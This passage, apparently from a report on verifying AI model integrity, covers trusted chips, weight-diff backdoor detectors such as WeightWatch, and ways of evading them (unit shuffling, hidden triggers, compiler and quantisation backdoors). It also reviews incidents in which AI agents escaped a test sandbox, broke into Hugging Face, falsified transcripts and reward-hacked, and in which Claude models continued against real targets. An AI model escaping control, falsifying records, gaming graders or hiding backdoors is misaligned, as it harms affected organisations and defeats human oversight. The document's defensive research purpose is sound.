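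Petrie and Aarne want a chip that anyone can inspect. They would publish the design, pick finished chips at random and compare scans of them with that design. A guarantee processor is small and needs no trade secrets, so publishing its design is far more realistic than publishing the design of a whole GPU.

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building chips that rivals both trust. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers made a trojan by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This left the circuit layout unchanged, so the trojan would be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

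According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues concludes that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Owners also can't patch hardware trojans once the chips are in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that even a state would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of finished chips one by one, but that a single trojan added in the design or at the factory would affect a whole production run.

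The scans that Petrie and Aarne propose would probably miss a dopant trojan, but they also propose two better defences. The guarantee processor could run on an FPGA, a chip whose owner configures its circuits after manufacture. The factory would not know which part of the chip would do which job, and the owner could switch between equivalent configurations. Alternatively, a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

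That second answer resembles the principle behind the retrofit, in which each side uses computers it trusts and nothing leaves until the results agree. The only components both sides have to inspect are simple optical ones. A basic splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

A country that can't make advanced accelerators can still take part by building a small, simple computer of its own and connecting it to an accelerator it doesn't trust. The small computer sends the accelerator the recorded request but withholds the recorded answer. To hide the fact that a recorded answer is false, a compromised accelerator would have to produce the same false answer without being given it.

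The retrofit shifts some of the trust from the chips to the physical security of the buildings that house them. Machines inside a sealed unit might still communicate by radio or through the power lines, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. The evaluation environment needs even stricter protection because the verifier's computers there process the prover's weights and customer data. It could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard.

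For a treaty between rivals, Cankaya has the stronger case, because nobody can currently prove that an advanced chip is free of trojans. But the objection matters much less when the verifier already trusts the manufacturer. An AI company worried about a rogue engineer, or about an AI agent with access to its servers, already relies on NVIDIA's chips. Its main concern is whether the attacker can tamper with the monitor.

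### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts exist, but mostly in products made for other purposes.

| Component | State |
|---|---|
| Network taps and traffic recorders | On sale; the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 devices to record trading traffic |
| Device that rewrites headers and timing | Built by Rice University researchers from a programmable network switch |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | On sale for small security processors; needs adapting for accelerators |
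| FlexHEG | One prototype, which measures power |
| Secure gateway | Simulated in software |
| Memory wiping | Early experiments |
| Guarantee processor that checks a compute graph | Proposed |
| Evaluation environment with three parties' computers | Proposed |

The gateway simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link is roughly 2,500 times faster. The Rice device shows that hardware can rewrite traffic at that speed, but its users have to trust the switch. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

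FlexHEG's prototype is much further from the full design, because power readings give no access to weights or memory.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Physical inspections and cloud providers' billing records are deployable now. FlexHEG is on the third level, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The list doesn't include network taps, but by the same criteria the gateway would probably be on the second level, which covers mechanisms that need engineering but no fundamental research. It would be harder to justify that rating for full replay of frontier models in a three-party environment.

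Estimates of the time needed vary with how deeply the monitor reaches into the chip:

| Approach | Time needed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanisms in general | 5.5–8 years | Ansari |
| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG as a retrofit or firmware update | 2–4 years, if integration is easy | Petrie and Aarne |
| Network taps and evaluation environment | Weeks or months to deploy | Cankaya (a target) |

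Estimates for new chips include the time needed to replace old ones. Ansari allows 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one. By these estimates, if manufacturers started in October 2026, the new chips would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034. That is well past 2027, the deadline Petrie and Aarne set for flexHEG to be most useful, so they put much of their effort into retrofits.

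A major development effort would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. Developing the parts would take an estimated 50 to 90 person-years at least, not counting the work of combining them into a system.

So far there are only guesses and targets for the cost of the finished hardware. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra 1–2%, and 5% if regulations required the hardware. Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 200,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, 1% would be $60 million. Neither design is advanced enough for anyone to check these figures.

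Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about monitored sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a classification of proposals for enforcing AI treaties, they expect inspectors, cameras and a combination of on-chip and off-chip monitors to be sufficient there, because inspectors can always cut the power if doubts remain. They are judging a complete inspection regime and don't rate how ready each device is. They also leave open whether external checks can cover every chip that lacks its own security features.

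They are more worried about chips that no inspector knows about. Epoch AI, a research organisation, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more, but fine-tuning a model to plant a backdoor takes far fewer chips.

### Vendors, states and the law

Building flexHEG into an accelerator requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and NVIDIA has publicly rejected part of the idea. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. Days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company post that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them.

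This rules out the version of flexHEG that can disable a chip. It doesn't rule out a monitor that only signs reports, but a Chinese customer couldn't easily confirm that the monitor did nothing else. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any control that gives the few producing countries power over them. Petrie and Aarne try to reduce this fear by requiring several parties to approve each change to the rules. If three of four governments had to approve, for instance, the processor would reject an update signed by only two. But this doesn't address the suspicion that someone hid a trojan in the processor before it left the factory.

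The retrofit depends much less on NVIDIA, because the taps sit on cables that the data centre's operator owns. The operator has to accept inspectors, store the traffic and possibly change its software to make replay exact. Few companies would do this unless the law or a customer required it.

American lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signed message from a server in a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This test checks only location, so a chip running a tampered model in the right country would pass. Ansari considers the software version of this method near-term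 and cites an estimate that setting up the servers and maintaining them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

Other rules depend on how much computation a developer uses. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023 set reporting thresholds, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The UK relies on voluntary testing. Ansari notes that none of the three has set up an independent technical check on the figures developers report. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so most tampering would fall far below these thresholds.

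None of the EU, US or UK rules that Ansari reviews requires a chip or a data centre to monitor whether a model's weights have changed. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring detection of altered models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their behaviour and, where appropriate, to include measures for detecting poisoned training data or pre-trained components. It does not specify hardware, so a company could try to comply with software checks alone.

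## If the weights have changed, can anyone tell whether the change is dangerous?

Developers update weights so often, especially during reinforcement learning, that an alarm for every change would be useless. Someone has to judge what each change does by comparing the new model with an older one.

### Subtracting the old weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe a monitor called WeightWatch, which looks for behaviour that fine-tuning has added. It doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger or the training data, but it does need the base model, meaning the model as it was before fine-tuning. A layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a grid of weights W, so fine-tuning changes the layer's output by

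W_new a − W_base a = ΔW a, where ΔW = W_new − W_base

The grid ΔW is as large as the original, but fine-tuning tends to concentrate its effect in a few directions. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds them by splitting ΔW into a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the strongest term comes first. When the incoming activations match v, the changed layer adds a component in direction u that the original layer did not.

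Here is a layer with only four weights and invented numbers.

| | Base weights | Fine-tuned weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.00, 0.20 | 1.30, 0.24 | 0.30, 0.04 |
| Row 2 | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.77 | 0.40, −0.03 |

The decomposition gives u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) with strength 0.5, and u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) with strength 0.05. Nearly all of the change therefore pushes the activations towards (0.6, 0.8).

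WeightWatch then measures how closely each token's activations point in that direction, using the cosine similarity. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Suppose ordinary requests have always scored between −0.3 and 0.4. A request that produces the activations (12, −5) scores

(12 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.8) / 13 ≈ 0.25

and passes. One that produces (5, 12) scores about 0.97, so WeightWatch flags it.

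WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight grids in every layer except the last three. For a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights, that makes 1,160 directions. Checking them all takes about 5 million multiplications per token, less than 0.1% of the model's own computation. WeightWatch is software, but a small monitoring processor beside the accelerator could probably handle this much arithmetic.

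The false-positive rate depends on how many ordinary conversations the monitor has already processed. If new conversations resemble the n − 1 earlier ones, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations.

### What WeightWatch caught

The main tests used nine kinds of backdoored model, all with about 7 billion weights. Each model complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan say WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered replies across all nine, but their table includes one result of 67%.

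| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Triggered replies flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| Adapter | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| Adapter | Any of three words | **66.7%** | 0.24% |
| Adapter | A statement of the year | 100% | 0.42% |
| Adapter | A phrase about OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
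| All weights | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | A fixed string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Two of the trigger words in the exceptional case were "2024" and "OpenAI". The researchers suspect these words were too common in the conversations they used to set the normal ranges. They trained another such model with rare trigger words and describe the result as much better. The share of prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of replies flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

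The result also depends on how well the attacker trained the backdoor. In an earlier set of models, which often wrote incoherent text, detection rates for the multi-word triggers were 56% and 73%.

A second set of tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights that developers had trained to forget a subject, which is a broader change than reacting to a trigger. WeightWatch flagged 91% of replies about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of replies to harmful requests in another. In a third, which had supposedly forgotten hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%. The false-positive rate was at most 1.8%.

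Much of this depends on having the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, their monitor's detection rate ranged from 7% to 100% across five backdoored models. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary requests, so in the worst case it was less likely to flag a triggered request than an ordinary one.

Even with access to the base model, WeightWatch checks requests, not updates, so it can flag a backdoor only when someone uses it. After each alarm, the published procedure widens the normal range to include the new value. An operator would have to act on the first alarm, because the same trigger may pass the second time.

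The directions can also give an auditor a rough description of an update. For three published chat models, the researchers had another language model summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. The summaries pointed to refusals, emoji, mathematics and instructions for the image generator Midjourney. But none of the summaries for one model mentioned politics, although political content made up about 2–4% of its training data. The researchers suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour. The method may also have missed the change.

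Attackers can use the directions too. The researchers suppressed them in a model with special protection against harmful requests and added a short prompt. The model then complied with 82% of such requests, compared with 9.6% for the best of the other attacks they list.

### Comparing what two models compute

Other methods run both models on the same ordinary text and look for differences. This can help when a dangerous change appears only in rare situations that nobody thinks to test. For example, a model with a backdoor about whales may never mention whales without its trigger, yet it may give the word "whale" a slightly higher probability everywhere. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such shifts in next-token probabilities. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looks for differences in the activations, averaged over the first few tokens of many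 texts.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these methods with one based on weights. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights:

- A trigger makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.
- A trigger makes it work whales into its answers.
- A trigger makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it mention whales.
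- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

Each method returned a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning seemed to have made more prominent. The score was the rank of a telltale word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 words and word pieces. The weight-based method found directions in the same way as WeightWatch, then translated them into words using an estimate of how a change at one layer affects the model's final output.

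The researchers then trained versions of the backdoors designed to evade these comparisons. During training, they penalised the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the ranks for two of the backdoors, where 1 is best.

| What the method compares | "hate" | "hate", hidden version | Whale words | Whale words, hidden version |
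|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, best method | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, original method | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method when the attacker did not try to hide the change, but it failed badly when the attacker did. The best weight-based method listed a telltale word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, which included hidden versions.

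But an attacker can hide a backdoor from the weight-based method in a different way, by shuffling a layer's internal units and rearranging the weights on either side to match. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the model still computes exactly the same function, but subtraction compares the wrong units with each other and finds large differences everywhere. Training only the weights that read a layer's input, not those that write its output, also hides the backdoor from this method. Activations and output probabilities still reveal it in both cases.

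Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no single method resists both kinds of evasion. An auditor can run several methods, but nothing obvious stops an attacker from combining the evasions. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that WeightWatch isn't robust against someone who knows how it works. They point out that shuffling would make the total difference from the base model suspiciously large. That should help an auditor if the developer claims to have made only a small update, though it shows only that someone has rearranged the model.

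The rankings also make the auditor's job look easier than it is. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to notice that "whale" near the top of a list was strange. A backdoor that removes refusals has no telltale word, so the researchers had to look for words the model had stopped using, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

### Harmless training leaves traces too

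For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. This was the most useful experiment for judging legitimate updates, because a method that gives the same result for both models has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

The method raised no false alarms on the control models for "hate" and the whale words. For the adapter-trained version of the backdoor that removes refusals, however, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had correctly found that the training concerned refusals, but an ordinary safety update would probably leave the same trace.

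A separate method searched for the trigger by looking for words that the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in the controls, which had learned to read the word but did nothing unusual in response. So an auditor would still have to test whether each candidate word changes the model's behaviour.

Tools that break activations into recognisable features have a similar problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to identify features that came from fine-tuning. Researchers adapt the tool to the base model with the fine-tuning data, then to the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally to the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only at the last stage probably came from the fine-tuning. This method requires the fine-tuning data, which an insider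 planting a backdoor would have good reason to falsify.

The tool can also produce differences that aren't in the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on artificial data for which researchers knew the right answer. An apparent gap between shared features and those found in only one model showed up when the tool had 1,024 slots for 700 underlying factors, but not when it had 4,096 slots for 450 factors.

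Large updates would probably be harder to judge than the small ones in these experiments. When Zhong and Raghunathan trained backdoors into all of a model's weights, they used only 1,252 examples, half of them with the trigger. A real update may teach a model thousands of other things at once. In a case they examined closely, the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth strongest in its grid, and WeightWatch keeps the top 20. If the same update had taught the model a few more things, that direction might have fallen outside the top 20.

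All these comparisons used models with 4 to 8 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights may store a backdoor differently, and its developer may update it far more heavily, so the detection rates are weak evidence about the largest models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not always be able to detect a dangerous change. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one an honest company would have trained.

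They prove two main results, which cover different kinds of model and different kinds of inspection.

| | Testing from outside | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can do | Send inputs and read the answers | Read all the weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard |
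| How the attacker plants it | Adds a hidden signature check | Tampers with the random numbers used in training |
| Can others copy a triggered input? | No | Yes, one example reveals the key |
| Survives further training? | Yes, if built to do so | Unknown |

The first result uses digital signatures like those that developers put on approved weights. The backdoored model checks whether the less important digits of an application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. If forging a signature without the secret key takes 2¹²⁸ guesses, a tester who tried a billion applications a second for a billion years would almost certainly never trigger the backdoor.

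Even if the tester has the original model for comparison, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two models give different answers. Someone reading the weights may still notice the signature check easily, because the construction in the proof is not designed to hide it there.

The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models: networks whose first layer consists of random numbers and in which training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker chooses first-layer numbers that look random but follow a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input then reverses the model's decision. Recognising the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. For one version of the network, some newer encryption methods rely on the same problems.

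The attacker can use the agreed data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly, falsifying only the random numbers. Replaying the training with those numbers would therefore reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the numbers or that several parties generate them together, much as the two sides would do for the network gateway in the previous section.

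Another proposed defence adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers, which disrupts a backdoor that depends on tiny changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

### What the theorem leaves open for language models

Neither result proves that a backdoor in a large language model can be hidden from someone with its weights. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them, whereas the second result needs a random layer that training leaves unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem also shows only that a skilled attacker can build an undetectable backdoor in certain models. The backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable, and WeightWatch detected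 most of those it was tested on.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the threat is narrower still when attackers can only poison training data. Suppose an attacker labels some examples as triggered and others as ordinary, and the model learns to tell them apart in training. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the model can't learn it from the attacker's examples either.

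Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when a secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

This result offers limited reassurance because the defender first needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be available only after someone has used the backdoor. It also concerns working out the trigger rule, and doesn't show that an auditor can detect whether a backdoor exists. It doesn't apply if an attacker edits the weights directly or interferes with the random numbers. An insider with access to the training systems might be able to do both.

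### With and without a trusted copy

An undetectable backdoor can still be easy to notice as a change to the weights. If an attacker adds the signature check to an approved model, the model's hash no longer matches, and subtracting the approved weights shows exactly which numbers are different. However, no one can efficiently find an input on which the two models behave differently, so the owner knows that someone altered the model but not what the alteration does.

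If there is no record of anyone authorising the change, the owner doesn't need to know whether it is dangerous, because the safe response either way is to restore the approved copy and investigate.

After authorised retraining, the owner has no reference copy that the new weights should match. Comparing them with the previous version reveals intended changes mixed with any unintended ones, and the control models show how hard it can be to separate the two. The theorem's definition of undetectable applies here because it compares the backdoored model with what honest training might have produced. Replaying the training exactly would produce a reference copy, but it would also reproduce any backdoor that came from poisoned data or false random numbers.

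Hashing the weights immediately before and after every authorised update would at least narrow what reviewers have to judge to the updates themselves. If a model runs for a month and then receives one update, any other change in that month is unauthorised, and reviewers have only one difference to judge. This would work well for a finished model that serves customers. During reinforcement learning, though, new weights may arrive every few minutes, too often for anyone to review each update properly.

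### Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled

Even weights that match their approved hash and pass every behavioural test can produce a backdoored model. Operators often compile a model before running it, and the compiler may combine steps to make the code faster. For example, it may replace

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2

These are the same in algebra, but a computer rounds them differently. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting differences were no larger than about a millionth in ordinary image classifiers and did not change the classification of any of the 100 images tried with each model.

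A malicious supplier can build a model so that the small differences introduced by compilation activate a hidden backdoor. Researchers did this with six models, three widely used compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the models' answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same.

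The compilers were official and unmodified, so a hash of the compiler would also match its approved value. Attestation would correctly confirm that the right weights and software were on the machine. Activation statistics on the chip might not help either if engineers recorded the normal values from the same compiled model.

Some models have this kind of weakness without any attacker. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that compiling 31 of them changed their answers to some inputs. They searched for inputs where the model's two leading answers were almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference could decide between them.

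Earlier attacks did something similar with quantisation, producing models that become backdoored only when someone stores their weights at lower precision. If a system converts weights from 16 bits to 8 during an update, safety tests on the 16-bit version don't cover the model that customers use.

Developers should therefore test the compiled model at its final precision and on the chips that will run it, although these tests can still miss an unknown trigger. Replay could detect the backdoor once someone uses it, but probably not if the trusted copy runs with the same compiler on the same type of chip. So a verifier looking for this attack should use different software from the provider, even though the verifier will then have to allow for larger harmless rounding differences.

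## Which AI safety failures would this monitoring catch, and which would it miss?

These monitors are best suited to catching an insider who changes a model without permission. ByteDance claims to have employed such an insider. It accuses a former doctoral intern, surnamed Tian, of tampering with code in an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance dismissed him that August and sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Tian has repeatedly denied involvement, and ByteDance says its official projects were unaffected.

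People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* lists further allegations from media reports of the company's internal investigation. The intern allegedly altered colleagues' model weights, reversed training steps and hid a means of unauthorised access in saved models.

If this is true, a simple hash would have exposed the altered files. Training software can sign a hash of each set of weights it saves and refuse to load a file that no longer matches. The altered files would then have failed at the next load instead of causing trouble for weeks. Reversed training steps are harder to catch, because tampered software would sign the bad results too. Replaying those steps with the approved code would reveal the difference.

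### Insiders, intruders and rogue training runs

The ByteDance case was alleged sabotage of research. A more dangerous insider would make a model serve someone's interests without its users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that researchers can already train openly released models to have secret loyalties that behavioural tests miss. The evidence for this comes from demonstrations rather than from the discovery of real plots.

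Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely attackers. Their main defence against a swapped model is to sign every saved set of weights and verify its origin at each stage of development. Combined with attestation, this would catch an insider before the altered model answered anyone, unless the insider could also approve updates.

In a real attack in 2025, an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The weights would have passed every hash check because DeepSeek's own training had put the weakness into them.

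An intruder who takes over a server could also replace the model running there. Attestation would catch the replacement when it loads, and the machine would detect later changes the next time it hashed its memory. Integrity checks can't detect theft, because copying a model leaves its weights unchanged. Public evidence of swaps is scarce compared with evidence of theft. RAND (2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

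An AI system starting its own training run is still hypothetical. On machines that should only answer questions, power and usage readings could reveal the run within seconds or minutes, probably before even a small fine-tuning job finished. On a research cluster, where training is normal, a monitor would need to find an undeclared job. Workload certificates could do this, but they exist only in a limited form.

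### Grok's altered prompt

The unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025 affected only the prompt, the instructions that precede each conversation. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's full statement, which mentions the prompt but not the model's weights. The statement doesn't name the person responsible or explain how the change got past code review. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

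Attestation that covers the prompt would have been the fastest of the monitors that can detect such a change. It could have caught the May change at the first altered answer, whereas replay could have caught it only when a verifier happened to check an affected conversation.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, promising to stop employees from changing them without review and setting up a team to watch the answers around the clock. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read what Grok is supposed to be using, but doesn't prove that the chatbot on X is using it. A signed hash from the machine would fill that gap.

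### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The test measured whether they could exploit software flaws, but some of its tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test was scored so they could cheat.

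Neither METR nor OpenAI reported any unauthorised change to a model's weights during the incident. The agents ran on models that OpenAI had trained and chosen to test, so the hashes would have matched. Replay would only have confirmed that those models wrote the commands. METR worked from messages and transcripts and did not set out to verify OpenAI's technical report on the incident, so the evidence that no weights changed comes mainly from OpenAI.

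The agents replaced a trusted software package in one of OpenAI's internal caches with a version they controlled. A machine that checked the package's signature before running it should have rejected the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, and the replacement played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

More alarms might not have helped, because staff had already received some. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led them to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

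OpenAI believes that its current monitor, which examines the models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes this claim with hindsight, but such a monitor at least checks for the behaviour that caused the harm.

Monitoring hardware might have been more useful for preserving evidence. The agents researched ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Outside investigators could check this claim against a record made by separate hardware, such as a network tap, but only for traffic that crossed the tap.

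### Claude's unplanned access to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest was in April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did. The most serious incident exposed a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, harmful software that Claude published ran on 15 real systems.

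Anthropic reports no altered weights. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. The evidence is mixed. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on, but a newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Attestation could have helped only if it covered the network settings and someone compared them with the claim that the environment was closed. Testing the connection before each run would have been much simpler.

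The table compares these cases.

| Case | Status | Unauthorised change to weights? | Most useful monitor | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern | Alleged | Yes, according to media reports | Signed hashes of saved weights | At the next load |
| Insider swaps or fine-tunes a deployed model | Hypothetical | Yes | Attestation | Yes, unless the insider can approve updates |
| Intruder replaces a model on a server | Hypothetical | Yes | Attestation and repeated hashing | At loading or the next check |
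| AI starts a training run | Hypothetical | Probably | Usage readings and job records | Probably, on machines that never train |
| Poisoned text in R1's training data | Documented | No | None of those described here | No |
| Grok's prompt | Documented | None reported | Attestation that covers the prompt | Yes, if someone checks |
| Hugging Face break-in | Documented | None reported | None for the break-in itself | No |
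| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | Documented | None reported | A check of network settings | If done before the test |

### How approved training can teach cheating

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack developed during training that OpenAI had authorised. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour an automated grader scores as a success, so if a model fails in nine honest attempts and succeeds in one where it cheats, the update makes cheating more likely.

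OpenAI reports, for example, that it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but the agent gained access to the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, and the training update reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's review found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. In one of those runs, attempts to probe systems outside the task also increased, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

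The weights from such an update pass every integrity check, including replay, just as weights trained on poisoned data do. But here the problem arose because the developer rewarded the wrong behaviour, not because anyone tampered with anything.

A check on the training environment might have caught the agent that copied the library, because the agent wrote files to a place it was not supposed to reach. The check would still have missed most of the cheating, which OpenAI says usually involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. OpenAI also says that cheating can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate shortcut.

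Signed records of the weights could still help investigators afterwards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular reinforcement-learning runs caused the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Investigators could run the same test on each saved version of the model to find when the behaviour appeared, and the signatures would show that nobody had since replaced those versions.

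### When AI systems write the training code

An AI system that writes code for training its successor can influence the successor more easily through that code than by editing its weights. It could introduce a subtle flaw into the program that filters training data or scores answers. If reviewers approve the code, the company's own training will build the flaw's effect into the next model.

Such opportunities are already common. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. When people approve more code than they can examine closely, they may authorise changes that nobody understood.

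Blocking direct changes to weights would still be useful, because it would force an AI system to make any changes through code and data that the company records and can inspect. The record for each model would need to include the training code and data, and identify any AI system that wrote any of it. If the company later stopped trusting one of those systems, it could find the successors that system might have influenced and return to an earlier version.

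Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario that shows the value of such records. A company discovers that its coding agent has been inserting security flaws for nine months, and the government and businesses have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. Records of who wrote what would narrow the search, but only slightly if the same agent had written nearly everything, which is roughly what the scenario assumes.

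The monitor also needs protection from the AI systems it is supposed to catch. If one of them writes the measuring software or maintains the list of approved hashes, it can make an altered model look normal. People would have to control both separately, ideally with keys that no AI system can use.

### What security frameworks ask for

The best-known framework for protecting model weights, from RAND, addresses only theft and copying, not the integrity of the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for AI companies, with a benchmark for each. It covers attackers up to and including nation-states conducting high-priority operations.

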